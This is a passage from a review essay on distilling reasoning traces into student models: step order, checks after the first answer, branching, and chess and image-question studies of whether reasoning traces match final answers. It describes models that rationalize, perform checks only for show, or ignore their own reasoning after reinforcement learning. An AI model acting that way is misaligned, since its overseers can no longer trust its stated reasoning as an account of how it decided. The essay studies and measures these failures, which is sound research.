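The evidence that students learn false connections is weaker. Splitting 2345 into 2 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5 is easy, and the pretrained students mastered it within about 2,500 training steps when it came at the start of the solution. Students trained on solutions that put the answer first took much longer. An and colleagues conclude that these students were using the earlier solution steps to predict the split. But in that layout the split comes last, after a long series of the student's own wrong calculations, so a student could also get it wrong by copying a number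 from them.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on 20,000 short logic proofs written for the proof checker Lean. The model trained on proofs in their original order did 20 percent better than the one trained on reversed proofs at writing commands that proved the theorem, though the paper's abstract gives an 11 percent improvement in proof success.

These experiments all compare an order with its reverse. None compares textbook order with discovery order, the two orders illustrated by the proof about x² + 4x + 5, so the criticism of textbooks is supported only by argument. A capable model might also find the square without writing it down, and would then lose little by learning from the textbook version.

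Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test on long traces in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. They wanted to show users a model's reasoning while making it less useful for competitors to train on. They rewrote traces so that each intermediate conclusion came before its reasoning, and removed remarks such as "hmm" and "wait". Most of the 31 people who compared the versions found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on AIME 2024 after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the originals.

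The rewriting changed both the order and the wording, so the order may account for only part of the loss. Still, the result fits the rule about predictability. In the pencil problem, a rewritten step might read "there are 36 pencils because three twelves make 36." The student has to produce 36 before the multiplication, which makes every step a small answer-first example.

Both the discovery-order proof and these rewritten traces start with something a textbook might put later, but this makes the next prediction easier in the proof and harder in the traces. The proof starts with the idea of looking for a square, which a student can get from the question and which guides the steps that follow. The traces start with an intermediate result, which the student usually has to calculate first.

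### Steps that can trade places

Some steps don't depend on each other. He, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* that models should be trained on such steps in different orders, so that they don't learn one fixed sequence as if it were the logic of the problem. Suppose a problem asks for the total number of pencils in 3 boxes of 12 red pencils and 2 boxes of 10 blue ones. A solution can count either colour first, but it has to count both before adding them.

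The researchers used logic questions that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions and listed which earlier steps each step needed. These lists form a dependency graph, from which a program can find every order that puts each step after the ones it needs. To measure how much freedom a solution has, they divide the number of valid orders by the number of all possible orders:

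F = (number of valid orders) / n!

where n is the number of steps. The solution about red and blue pencils has three steps and two valid orders, so F = 2/6, or about 0.33. A solution in which every step depends on the previous one has only one valid order.

The researchers trained three models on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with and without roughly 600 reordered solutions per dataset. They also tried reordering the steps at random, ignoring the dependency graph. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, across the three datasets.

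| Model | Original solutions | With valid reorderings | With random reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 68.1 | 66.4 |

Valid reorderings helped all three models by two or three points on average, although Llama-2-13B got slightly worse on one dataset. Random reorderings also helped two of the models, and for Llama-3-8B they were nearly as good as valid ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional training text rather than from learning that the order is flexible. He and colleagues matched the number of training steps to rule out this explanation in a separate experiment on shuffling the premises in the question, but they didn't do the same for the reordered solutions.

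The dependency graph mattered more when the steps depended heavily on each other. In FOLIO, the dataset with the least freedom, about half of the solutions had an F below 0.1. When the test questions had shuffled premises, random reordering scored 7.6 points lower than valid reordering for Llama-3-8B and 4.7 points lower for Llama-2-13B. For Mistral-7B, the two scored almost the same.

This mostly agrees with the work on proof order. Counting the red pencils doesn't help to predict the number of blue ones, so both orders satisfy the rule that each step should follow what makes it predictable. The two proposals could lead to different orders when one step makes another easier to predict but isn't logically necessary for it. In the proof about x² + 4x + 5, the fact that squares are never negative doesn't depend on any other line, so a dependency graph would allow it at the start or near the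 end. An and colleagues would put it at the start, while He and colleagues would train on both versions. Neither team tested a case like this.

Another reason to be cautious about the gains is that GPT-4o-mini was given the correct label when it wrote the solutions. Putting its steps in a different valid order doesn't remove any influence the label had on them.

### Solutions that change direction too often

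Long traces also include false starts, and a writer can try many ideas briefly or follow a few a long way. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers that differ in this respect, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers solved the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer. They trained four student models on each teacher's solutions and tested them on five sets of competition problems.

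| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Trained on gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The students did better with the gpt-oss solutions, even though they predicted that text less well. Their training loss ended at about 0.6 with gpt-oss and between 0.2 and 0.3 with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute the lower loss to a larger share of routine text in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, such as simple calculations, which a student can predict without learning much. Putting hints before the steps they support may help a student, but text that is easy to predict isn't necessarily good training material.

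Another model labeled each reasoning step as proposing a new idea, continuing the current one, verifying something or going back. New ideas made up 33.3% of the steps in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 22.5% in the gpt-oss solutions. After proposing an idea, DeepSeek-R1 immediately proposed another one 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. When trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Qwen3-8B also jumped from one new idea to the next more often, and sometimes returned to ideas that had already failed.

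If many of these branches lead nowhere, removing steps from the DeepSeek-R1 solutions should do little harm. The researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from both the DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss solutions and trained the students again. The students trained on gpt-oss solutions got noticeably worse, while those trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions barely changed and improved on some tests.

Next, they ranked the DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the proportion of steps containing branching words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively", and dropped those with the highest proportions. They kept the total amount of training the same. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 57.4% when trained on all the solutions.

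| Share of solutions kept | Least branching kept (%) | Most branching kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| 80% | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| 50% | 59.6 | 56.2 |

Dropping the half of the solutions that branched most raised the average by 2.2 points, while dropping the other half lowered it by 1.2. Dropping the longest 20% lowered the average by 2.9 points, so the gain isn't simply due to removing long solutions. The best result is still about three points below training on gpt-oss. Branching, at least as measured by these words, therefore explains less than half of the gap between the teachers.

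Differences between the problems in each half may also explain some of the gain, because a solution can branch often when its problem is hard or unusual. Lee and colleagues checked for this in their experiment by training students on other solutions to the same problems. The same check could be done here by training students on the gpt-oss solutions to each half. If the half with less branching also gave better results with gpt-oss, the choice of problems would account for part of the 2.2 points.

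This finding may be compatible with the deletion experiment of Li, Cao and colleagues, who concluded that students need examples of dead ends and recovery. Their experiment deleted all of a student's examples of turning back, while this one kept plenty of them and dropped the solutions with the most. Examples of abandoning a bad idea may help a student even if solutions that abandon twenty in a row do not.

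### What the order of steps teaches

A student model trained on solutions whose steps build on each other learns to build on its own earlier steps. If the training steps are reordered in a way that breaks those connections, the model copies the surface of the reasoning, including opening words such as "Wait", and becomes less accurate on problems that need several steps. Reordering independent steps doesn't cause this harm and may help a little.

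It is less clear whether training on badly ordered steps makes a student rationalize. A student trained on shuffled steps might try to derive its answer and fail because its steps don't connect, or it might guess an answer early and write steps to fit it. Either would lower its accuracy. The studies of shuffling, proof order, reordering and branching measured accuracy but didn't test whether the students' answers depended on their reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues state that checking whether a solution is valid doesn't measure this either.

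The most direct evidence that the order of steps can change how a model gets its answer comes from models that write no reasoning. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to answer arithmetic puzzles such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, what is c?" When the statements always came in the order needed to solve the puzzle, the model solved every puzzle with up to five steps, the most it saw in training, and 99% of those with six.

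Researchers studied how a model solved arithmetic puzzles after training on statements in a fixed order. They replaced some of its internal activations with activations from a slightly different puzzle and measured the effect on the answer. The model worked out each intermediate value in turn and used it to calculate the next. When the training statements came in random order, the model learned to combine the numbers without tracking the variables. This shortcut works for addition but fails when a variable is subtracted, as in d = 5 − a.

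Whether the model calculated step by step or took a shortcut therefore depended on the order in which it was given the same information. But Lin and colleagues reordered the question, not a worked solution, and their model wrote no reasoning, so it couldn't rationalize its answers. Their experiment also shows that an immediate answer isn't always a guess, since the model trained on ordered statements had worked through all the steps internally.

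The student models of Li, Cao and colleagues would suit a test of rationalizing, because their responses separate the thoughts from the write-up. One could ask the student trained on shuffled steps for its answer before the thoughts, after them, and after the write-up. If its final answer were already highly probable before the first thought, and changing the thoughts didn't change the answer, the student would probably be rationalizing. If the answer became probable only during the write-up, the student would be deriving it there, and the thousands of tokens of thoughts before it wouldn't have helped.

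## How much checking follows the first answer

After reaching an answer, a model often recalculates, tries a second method or writes "let me double-check". When developers train on such traces, this checking becomes part of the worked example, as in the pencil solution that checks its 31. A check is part of how the model decides only if it could have overturned a wrong answer; otherwise it just justifies an answer the model has already settled on.

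### Finding the candidate answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what usually happens after a model's first answer. The study collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each reasoning trace line by line and listed every candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or is one trivial step from doing so. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives 7000456, the candidate is 456. A separate program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

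Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if both candidates are right, or if both are the same wrong answer. It is corrective if the first is wrong and the second is right. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective.

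The counting method is biased towards confirmation. gpt-oss-120b had instructions to record an answer every time it appeared, so a trace that gives 31 and then repeats it as "therefore, 31" counts as having a confirmatory reflection, even if the model checked nothing. A model that is usually right at first also has few mistakes to correct, and each time it repeats a right answer, it adds to the confirmatory total.

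Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids both problems. The table shows this comparison for Qwen3-8B. The column on repaired errors is calculated from the accuracies by dividing the net gain by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Test | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | First errors repaired, net (%) | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
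| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 2,522 | 2,345 |

Averaged over the five tests, the text after the first answer added 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B and between 1.5 and 3.1 for the other models, a small gain for thousands of tokens. But on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B seems to have corrected two thirds of its wrong first answers, which makes it unlikely that its checking does nothing. On AIME 2024 it corrected almost none. It may have failed to detect those errors, or detected them but been unable to find the right answer.

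Some of the apparent repairs may be extraction errors. When gpt-oss-120b mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, a sound trace appears to contain a wrong first answer that is later corrected. Four people reviewed 426 of the listed candidates and accepted 94%, but the gain on MATH-500 is only five points, so such mistakes could explain much of it.

Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate and made it answer. Its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 that the table implies, and it used 30% fewer tokens. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the small model that determined when to stop was trained on gpt-oss-120b's labels and could have stopped Qwen3-8B at the same false candidates.

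### Training on one answer or six

Kang and colleagues next tested whether the checking is useful as training data. They took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut each at six different points, after the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written the trace then wrote a final answer from each shortened version, so that no example ended abruptly. The researchers dropped the fewer than 0.5% of examples in which this answer differed from the last candidate. They trimmed each of the six datasets to 28 million tokens and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

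With Qwen3-8B's traces, students trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than students trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later correction for only 0.3, even though the six-candidate students wrote 5,636 more tokens of checking after their first answer. The text before the first answer stayed about the same length.

Later correction supplied a larger share of the gain with DeepSeek-R1's traces, at 30% compared with 7% for the other teacher's. The total gain with DeepSeek-R1's traces was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from later correction.

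Reflections improve the answer they follow, and Wadhwa and colleagues found the same effect when they put explanations after the answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections help by showing several ways to solve the same problem, but they didn't test this. Testing it would require comparing reflections that try a new method with reflections that repeat the old calculation.

Solutions with six candidates are longer, so 28 million tokens covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for solutions with one candidate. If training on more problems helps, the students trained on six candidates were at a disadvantage, and the benefit of the extra text on each problem is larger than four points. The comparison can't separate the effect of more checking from the effects of fewer problems and longer examples, but it does show that with a fixed number of training tokens, these students gained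 more from long solutions to fewer problems.

The result may also not apply to all problems. Most of the eight models gave more candidate answers on easy tests than on hard ones (Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024), so keeping only traces that repeat the right answer more than six times probably over-represents easy problems.

### Adding examples of successful correction

Perhaps the student models didn't learn to correct themselves because they had seen so few corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues found one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and another in which every candidate answer was right. They built five datasets from these problems, each with a different share of corrective traces. They measured p(F→T), the probability that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

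| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama: p(F→T) | Llama: accuracy (%) | Qwen: p(F→T) | Qwen: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 26.9 | 0.041 | 44.1 |
| 25% | 0.059 | 26.2 | 0.046 | 44.8 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 27.3 | 0.045 | 43.1 |
| 75% | 0.050 | 25.6 | 0.043 | 44.4 |
| 100% | 0.053 | 26.6 | 0.036 | 44.1 |

Neither student became better at correcting itself. Every row has the same number of problems, which removes the confound in the first experiment. But a corrective trace needed only one correction, and the rest of its reflections could be confirmatory, so even the 100% dataset may have contained far more confirmation than correction. A corrective trace also trains the student to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction.

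Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, take the flat p(F→T) as evidence that SFT teaches a model to write "let me recheck" without teaching it when to change its answer. They argue that a loss summed over tokens mostly trains the attempts, because each attempt takes hundreds of tokens and the decision to stop or try again takes very few. In their view, RL also trains the decision because it scores the whole response.

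The argument about the loss is plausible, but p(F→T) can't establish it. A student that detected every mistake but never found the right answer would score zero on it. Comparing how often a student abandons wrong answers with how often it abandons right ones would be a better measure of its decisions. Kang and colleagues' comparison of two models before and after RL also fits the theory poorly. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later correction rose by only 0.1 and 0.3.

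Other experiments suggest that SFT can teach correction. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. When the error was in its own response to a GSM8K problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer less than 3% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, most of them not about mathematics, raised that rate to 36%. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on corrected attempts improved both a model's first answers and its success at correcting itself.

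Tsui's result needn't conflict with the flat results in Kang and colleagues' table. Tsui compared a student with the same model before it was trained on such traces, while all five of Kang and colleagues' datasets contained plenty of reflection. A student may learn to check its work from any of the five, and the share of checks that find an error may matter little.

### A check that agreed, or one that couldn't disagree

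The share of confirmatory reflections doesn't show whether the model is really checking its answers, just as an auditor's 95% approval rate doesn't show whether the auditor examined the accounts carefully or signed without reading them. When the pencil solution adds 5 to 31 and gets 36, the model may have done a real check that agreed with its first answer, or it may have written something that looks like a check but would have agreed with any first answer.

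Some ways of labelling traces don't make this distinction. The rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) put "I still get 70" in the same class as a check that misses a real error, because neither corrects a mistake. That is reasonable for saving tokens, but it can't show whether a check was real.

Measuring the answer's probability during a check doesn't establish whether the check is real either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified steps at which a model seemed to have settled on its answer and the answer's probability barely moved. In 314 traces with such steps, the answer never changed during them. This follows partly from how the steps were chosen. A real check of an answer that is already 99% probable would also leave the answer and its probability almost unchanged.

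They also replaced these steps with text from other traces. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps, so the model was making little use of the original steps. In a related test, cutting the trace at such a step worked better than cutting it nearby, but only on tasks with simple answers, such as logic puzzles. The two cuts did equally well on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, so these results don't justify calling all late reasoning in mathematics padding.

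It is more informative to insert an answer just before the check, trying both a wrong one, such as 33 in the pencil problem, and the right one. A real check should reject the wrong answer more often than the right one, at least on problems the model can solve, while a check that is only for show should accept both.

A related test leaves the check as it was and corrupts only the steps before it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, use this idea to score each step s of a trace:

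TTS(s) = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is how much the final answer's probability changes when the numbers in s are altered and the earlier steps are left intact. S is the same change when the earlier steps are already corrupted. A real check that agrees can have a small N, since the earlier steps already support the answer. S is therefore the more useful half here. If the model relies on the check, its answer should return to 31 when the check is intact, despite the corrupted steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found examples in which the model followed a correct check and others in which it ignored one. In MATH problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large recent model, scored 0.005 or less, though most low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations.

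Tests with planted errors give some support to both readings. In Tsui's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned to reason through SFT on long traces, reached the right answer on 92% of GSM8K problems despite an error planted in its own response. That model's checking can clearly correct errors in what comes before it. But a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

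Checking also seems to become less effective as a trace goes on. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks pointing out an early error into Qwen3-8B's traces. The model corrected the error 67% of the time during its first solution, but less than 5% of the time during later ones. In 64% of those later cases it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in 31% it changed nothing. If this holds more widely, the first check after an answer deserves more trust than later ones.

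### Cutting the text after the conclusion

Kang and colleagues found that more text after the first answer makes better training data. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that removing such text can help. They collected 4,780 traces with correct answers, written by Qwen3-235B and a DeepSeek model. An editor model, Qwen3.5-27B, looked for the point where the reasoning already supported the answer and deleted everything after it except the final answer. It couldn't rewrite anything. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500, GSM8K and the AMC23 competition problems.

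| Student | Writer of the traces | Original traces | Edited traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-235B | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-235B | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3 | 83.3 |

Llama's gains are large. Qwen's come mostly from AMC23, where each problem counts for 2.5 points, and equal three extra problems with one set of traces and two with the other. The comparison also leaves out the models before fine-tuning, so training on the edited traces may have improved Llama or may only have harmed it less than training on the originals did.

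To test whether shorter examples explained the whole gain, He and colleagues cut a similar amount of text from the end of each trace, regardless of where the reasoning had concluded. Llama then scored 29.0%, compared with 49.3% when a small model trained to imitate the editor chose the cut. The location of the cut therefore matters. But random cuts also remove steps the solution needs, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from shorter text, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

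Part of Llama's gain may come from finishing its responses before it runs out of tokens. Its responses averaged 3,500 to 5,000 tokens after training on the original traces and about 1,900 after training on the edited ones. In one example, the student trained on the original traces had to work out how far a driver was from home. It got 315 miles, checked, got 175, and compared the two until it ran out of tokens. Although He and colleagues describe the first answer as correct, the right answer is 45 miles. The mismatch therefore did reflect a mistake, but the student couldn't find it or stop looking for it.

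The two studies disagree about whether more text after the answer helps, and their training budgets don't explain why. Kang and colleagues' better students saw half as many problems, and He and colleagues' better students saw the same problems with less text, so the better method was at a disadvantage in both studies. Where the examples were cut is a likelier explanation. Kang and colleagues' shortest examples stopped at the first candidate answer, however well supported it was, and their longest stopped at the sixth. He and colleagues' editor kept everything up to the point where it judged the answer secure, which could include several checks, and removed the rest, however long it was. A few checks may help a student, while a very long series may teach it to keep checking without making progress. The size of the student may matter too, since cutting helped most in a model with only 3 billion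 parameters.

Two other results fit this middle position. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to check its work, and removing verification steps raised its average accuracy from 57.0% to 63.0%. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), Hwang, Yun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different parts of the same traces. It scored 65.8% with full traces, 67.5% with the middle removed and 62.2% with only the beginning, so the end of a trace can be worth keeping even when the middle is not.

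## Chess models before and after reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments on layout stopped after supervised fine-tuning, but developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning, which often scores only the final answer. A habit learned from worked examples could fade, persist or grow stronger during that stage. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) followed one model through both stages in *Reasoning Through Chess* and varied the chess data used for fine-tuning.

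Chess is useful for studying how training shapes reasoning because language models play it badly, so most of a trained model's skill comes from the training under study. A chess engine can also grade every move. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose a legal move only 8% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that models trained with RL on chess stayed far below expert level, apparently because they understood too little chess beforehand. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach chess knowledge as well as reasoning habits.

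### Single moves and lines

The two main datasets show the model a board as a grid of letters. A move consists of its starting and finishing squares. In the single-move dataset, the prompt asks for the best move immediately, and the whole target solution in one sample is

f4g2

In the line dataset, the target gives the best play for both sides over the next four to six half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), then the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. One sample is

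e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]

The last item means that the evaluation falls by 21 hundredths of a pawn.

Neither dataset contains reasoning in words. In two of the three large runs, the researchers fine-tuned on 60 million tokens of single moves or lines, mixed with smaller amounts of nearly all their other data. This included solutions by Llama 4 Maverick that discuss the position before choosing a move, and a program's written-out search through possible continuations. The models therefore saw some examples that reason before choosing a move, but the researchers weren't comparing those. In the third run, they trained on the single-move mix and then on the line mix, for 120 million tokens in total.

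Reinforcement learning then used about 16,000 problems of four kinds: playing the best move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The model wrote eight responses to each problem. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was true or supported the answer.

To assess the reasoning, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b read 400 responses from each model and give three scores from 1 to 10, for how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well the chosen move matched it. They call the last score faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning trace describes what produced the move.

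### Similar play, different traces

Each cell in the table gives the result before and after RL. A move's rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, and reasoning quality is the average of the judge's three scores.

| Measure | Single moves | Lines | Single moves, then lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal (%) | 55 → 98 | 52 → 93 | 54 → 98 |
| Average rank of legal moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
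| Best of five (%) | 29 → 60 | 28 → 57 | 31 → 62 |
| Worst of five (%) | 33 → 58 | 33 → 62 | 31 → 64 |
| Moves named in the trace that were legal (%) | 48 → 83 | 48 → 88 | 47 → 90 |
| Reasoning quality (1–10) | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The single-move model and the line model ended up about equally good at choosing among five moves, though the single-move model was better at finding a move unaided. Both also outscored gpt-oss-120b at that task, whose legal moves had an average rank of 0.66. (This doesn't make them strong players. Even the best of the three did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3.)

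After RL, the single-move model often played a move unrelated to its trace, while the line model's traces mostly continued to match its moves. In one response, the single-move model considered moving the king to f2, then making the rooks more active, but played b2b3, which it hadn't mentioned. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The researchers plot the faithfulness score on its own but tabulate only the average of the three scores. Because no score can be below 1, the single-move model's average of 2.2 means its faithfulness score can't be higher than about 4.7. The line model's average of 5.1 doesn't usefully limit its faithfulness score, so the claim that its traces stayed consistent depends on the plotted scores.

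### Both datasets put the move first

The line dataset has an answer-first layout. If the question is which move to play, the answer is the first item, e8c8, and under the factorization the model has to predict it from the board alone. The later moves show what would follow, like an explanation written after an answer. The evaluation comes last, so the model can use the whole line to predict it.

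The single-move dataset uses the answer-only layout, so both datasets train the model to name a move before any analysis. The two models still developed different habits, so the position of the answer can't be the only cause. The difference may come from what follows the answer, since the line dataset also trains the model to work out the move's consequences and judge the result.

The single-move dataset also covers several times as many boards as the dataset of lines for the same token budget, because each target has only four tokens to learn. The single-move model may therefore have learned to choose moves in a much wider range of positions, and so needed its reasoning less.

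### Rationalizing and ignoring

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the single-move model had strong hidden skill but weak verbal reasoning, and that it may be rationalizing a move it has "already decided". The first suggestion is plausible, because fine-tuning trained the model to go straight from the board to a move, and it could still do so after writing a trace. RL would reward a good move even if the trace was poor.

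The second part doesn't fit the example, because a model rationalizing b2b3 would have argued for it, and this trace never named the move or argued for anything in particular. The model seems to have ignored its reasoning instead.

Successful rationalizing would also earn a high score. A model could select a knight move as soon as it is given the board, then write four sentences in favour of that move and play it, and the trace would agree perfectly with the move. The line model could be doing this, in which case its traces would be more consistent than the single-move model's but no more informative about how it chose.

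A simple test of the hidden-skill account would be to make the single-move model choose moves without a reasoning trace after RL. If it played as well as it does with a trace, it didn't need one. Inserting an argument for a different move into the line model's trace would test whether that model follows its reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report neither test, but they do show that longer responses don't explain the single-move model's improvement.

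They suggest that predicting several moves and an evaluation taught the line model a world model of chess, meaning an internal grasp of how positions change and how good they are. Their other tests give this only mixed support. After RL, the line model correctly answered 65% of factual questions about a board, such as whether a king was in check, compared with 71% for the single-move model. The line model scored slightly higher on unusual checkmate puzzles, at 8.5% against 5.3%. These tests don't measure a world model directly, but they don't show the clear advantage one might expect from having one.

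### Smaller runs and an earlier draft

Before the large runs, the researchers tested each kind of data with 15 million tokens of fine-tuning and about 8,000 RL problems. The table shows how the average reasoning score changed.

| Data under test | Where the move or verdict stands | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick's solutions | After the reasoning | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Written-out search | After the reasoning | 4.4 | 2.3 |
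| Explanations of a proposed move | Verdict after the explanation | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Short factual questions | No move to choose | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Single moves | Alone | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Lines | First | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Single moves, mixed with other data | Alone | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Lines, mixed with other data | First | 4.7 | 3.1 |

At this scale, training on lines didn't preserve the model's reasoning. The score fell to 2.4 with lines and 2.1 with single moves, and mixing in other data helped only a little. The clear contrast between the two formats appeared only in the large runs, so it may require more training as well as the right format.

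The results for reason-first data are also hard to reconcile with the view that where the move appears in an example decides the habit. The written-out search compares the alternatives before giving the chosen move, yet the score fell to 2.3. It fell only to 3.9 with short factual questions, which the model answers without reasoning. Each figure is an average of three scores, so part of each fall may reflect clumsy or wasteful reasoning rather than a mismatch between the reasoning and the move.

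Reason-first training may still work in chess despite the poor results with written-out search. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) turned an expert system's calculations into step-by-step explanations and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on them. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 48.1%, higher than that of any open-source model they compared. They describe the resulting explanations as faithful, but an explanation can match the expert system's calculations without describing how the trained model chose its move.

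The judge's scores are not very stable either. In a draft from the previous year, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025), the model trained on explanations of a proposed move scored 6.1 after RL. The later version reports 2.4, although the playing results are identical. The draft treated these explanations, which follow a move through several turns, as further evidence that multi-move data keeps reasoning faithful. The later version bases that claim on lines alone. The scores in the main contrast barely changed, from 2.2 and 5.3 in the draft to 2.2 and 5.1.

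The judge's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's ratings and 0.43 with another's, so they roughly match human judgment. They don't measure whether statements about the board are true. The original Qwen model scored 6.3, higher than any of the trained chess models, although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

The study covers one base model and one game, with a single run of each training recipe. It is good evidence that two models with similar skill can differ greatly in whether their reasoning traces match their answers, but weaker evidence that the difference came from training on lines rather than from the amount of data, the data mixture or chance.

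### Reinforcement learning on questions about images

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar drift without a fine-tuning stage like the one used for chess, whose many bare moves might make chess unusual. They applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, using about 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting objects. A response earned 0.1 for using the right format and 1 if it also gave the right answer.

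Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the conclusion of each trace matched the final answer. As RL continued, accuracy generally rose, but traces tended to match the answers less often. In one response, the model concluded several times in its trace that a room had one curtain, then chose the option for two. The researchers plot the decline but don't state its size. The judging was more reliable than in chess, since three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

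The researchers also tested whether models need their reasoning on such questions. They took five models that other teams had trained with RL from the same Qwen model and replaced their reasoning with an empty remark. Across five sets of questions, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two. A model that can answer this well without reasoning loses little reward when its reasoning points to a different answer. The hidden-skill account of the chess results predicts the same pattern.

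But disagreement between trace and answer isn't always a fault. When the researchers started a trace with a false statement about the image, some models continued the false reasoning but still gave the right answer. The models that best resisted such statements were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions. A fully consistent model would have given the wrong answer unless it corrected the false statement in its trace.

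Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the trace supported it. This helped keep traces and answers consistent, so RL doesn't inevitably cause the drift. But when the training questions also included true and false hints, the model learned to follow the true hints, which easily earned full reward, and didn't learn to tell them from the false ones. Rewarding agreement could also encourage rationalizing, because a trace written to fit a correct answer would still earn credit.

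They report that results varied widely between runs with different random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets. The chess comparison used only one run per recipe, so seed variation could also have affected its results.

### Four checkpoints of one model

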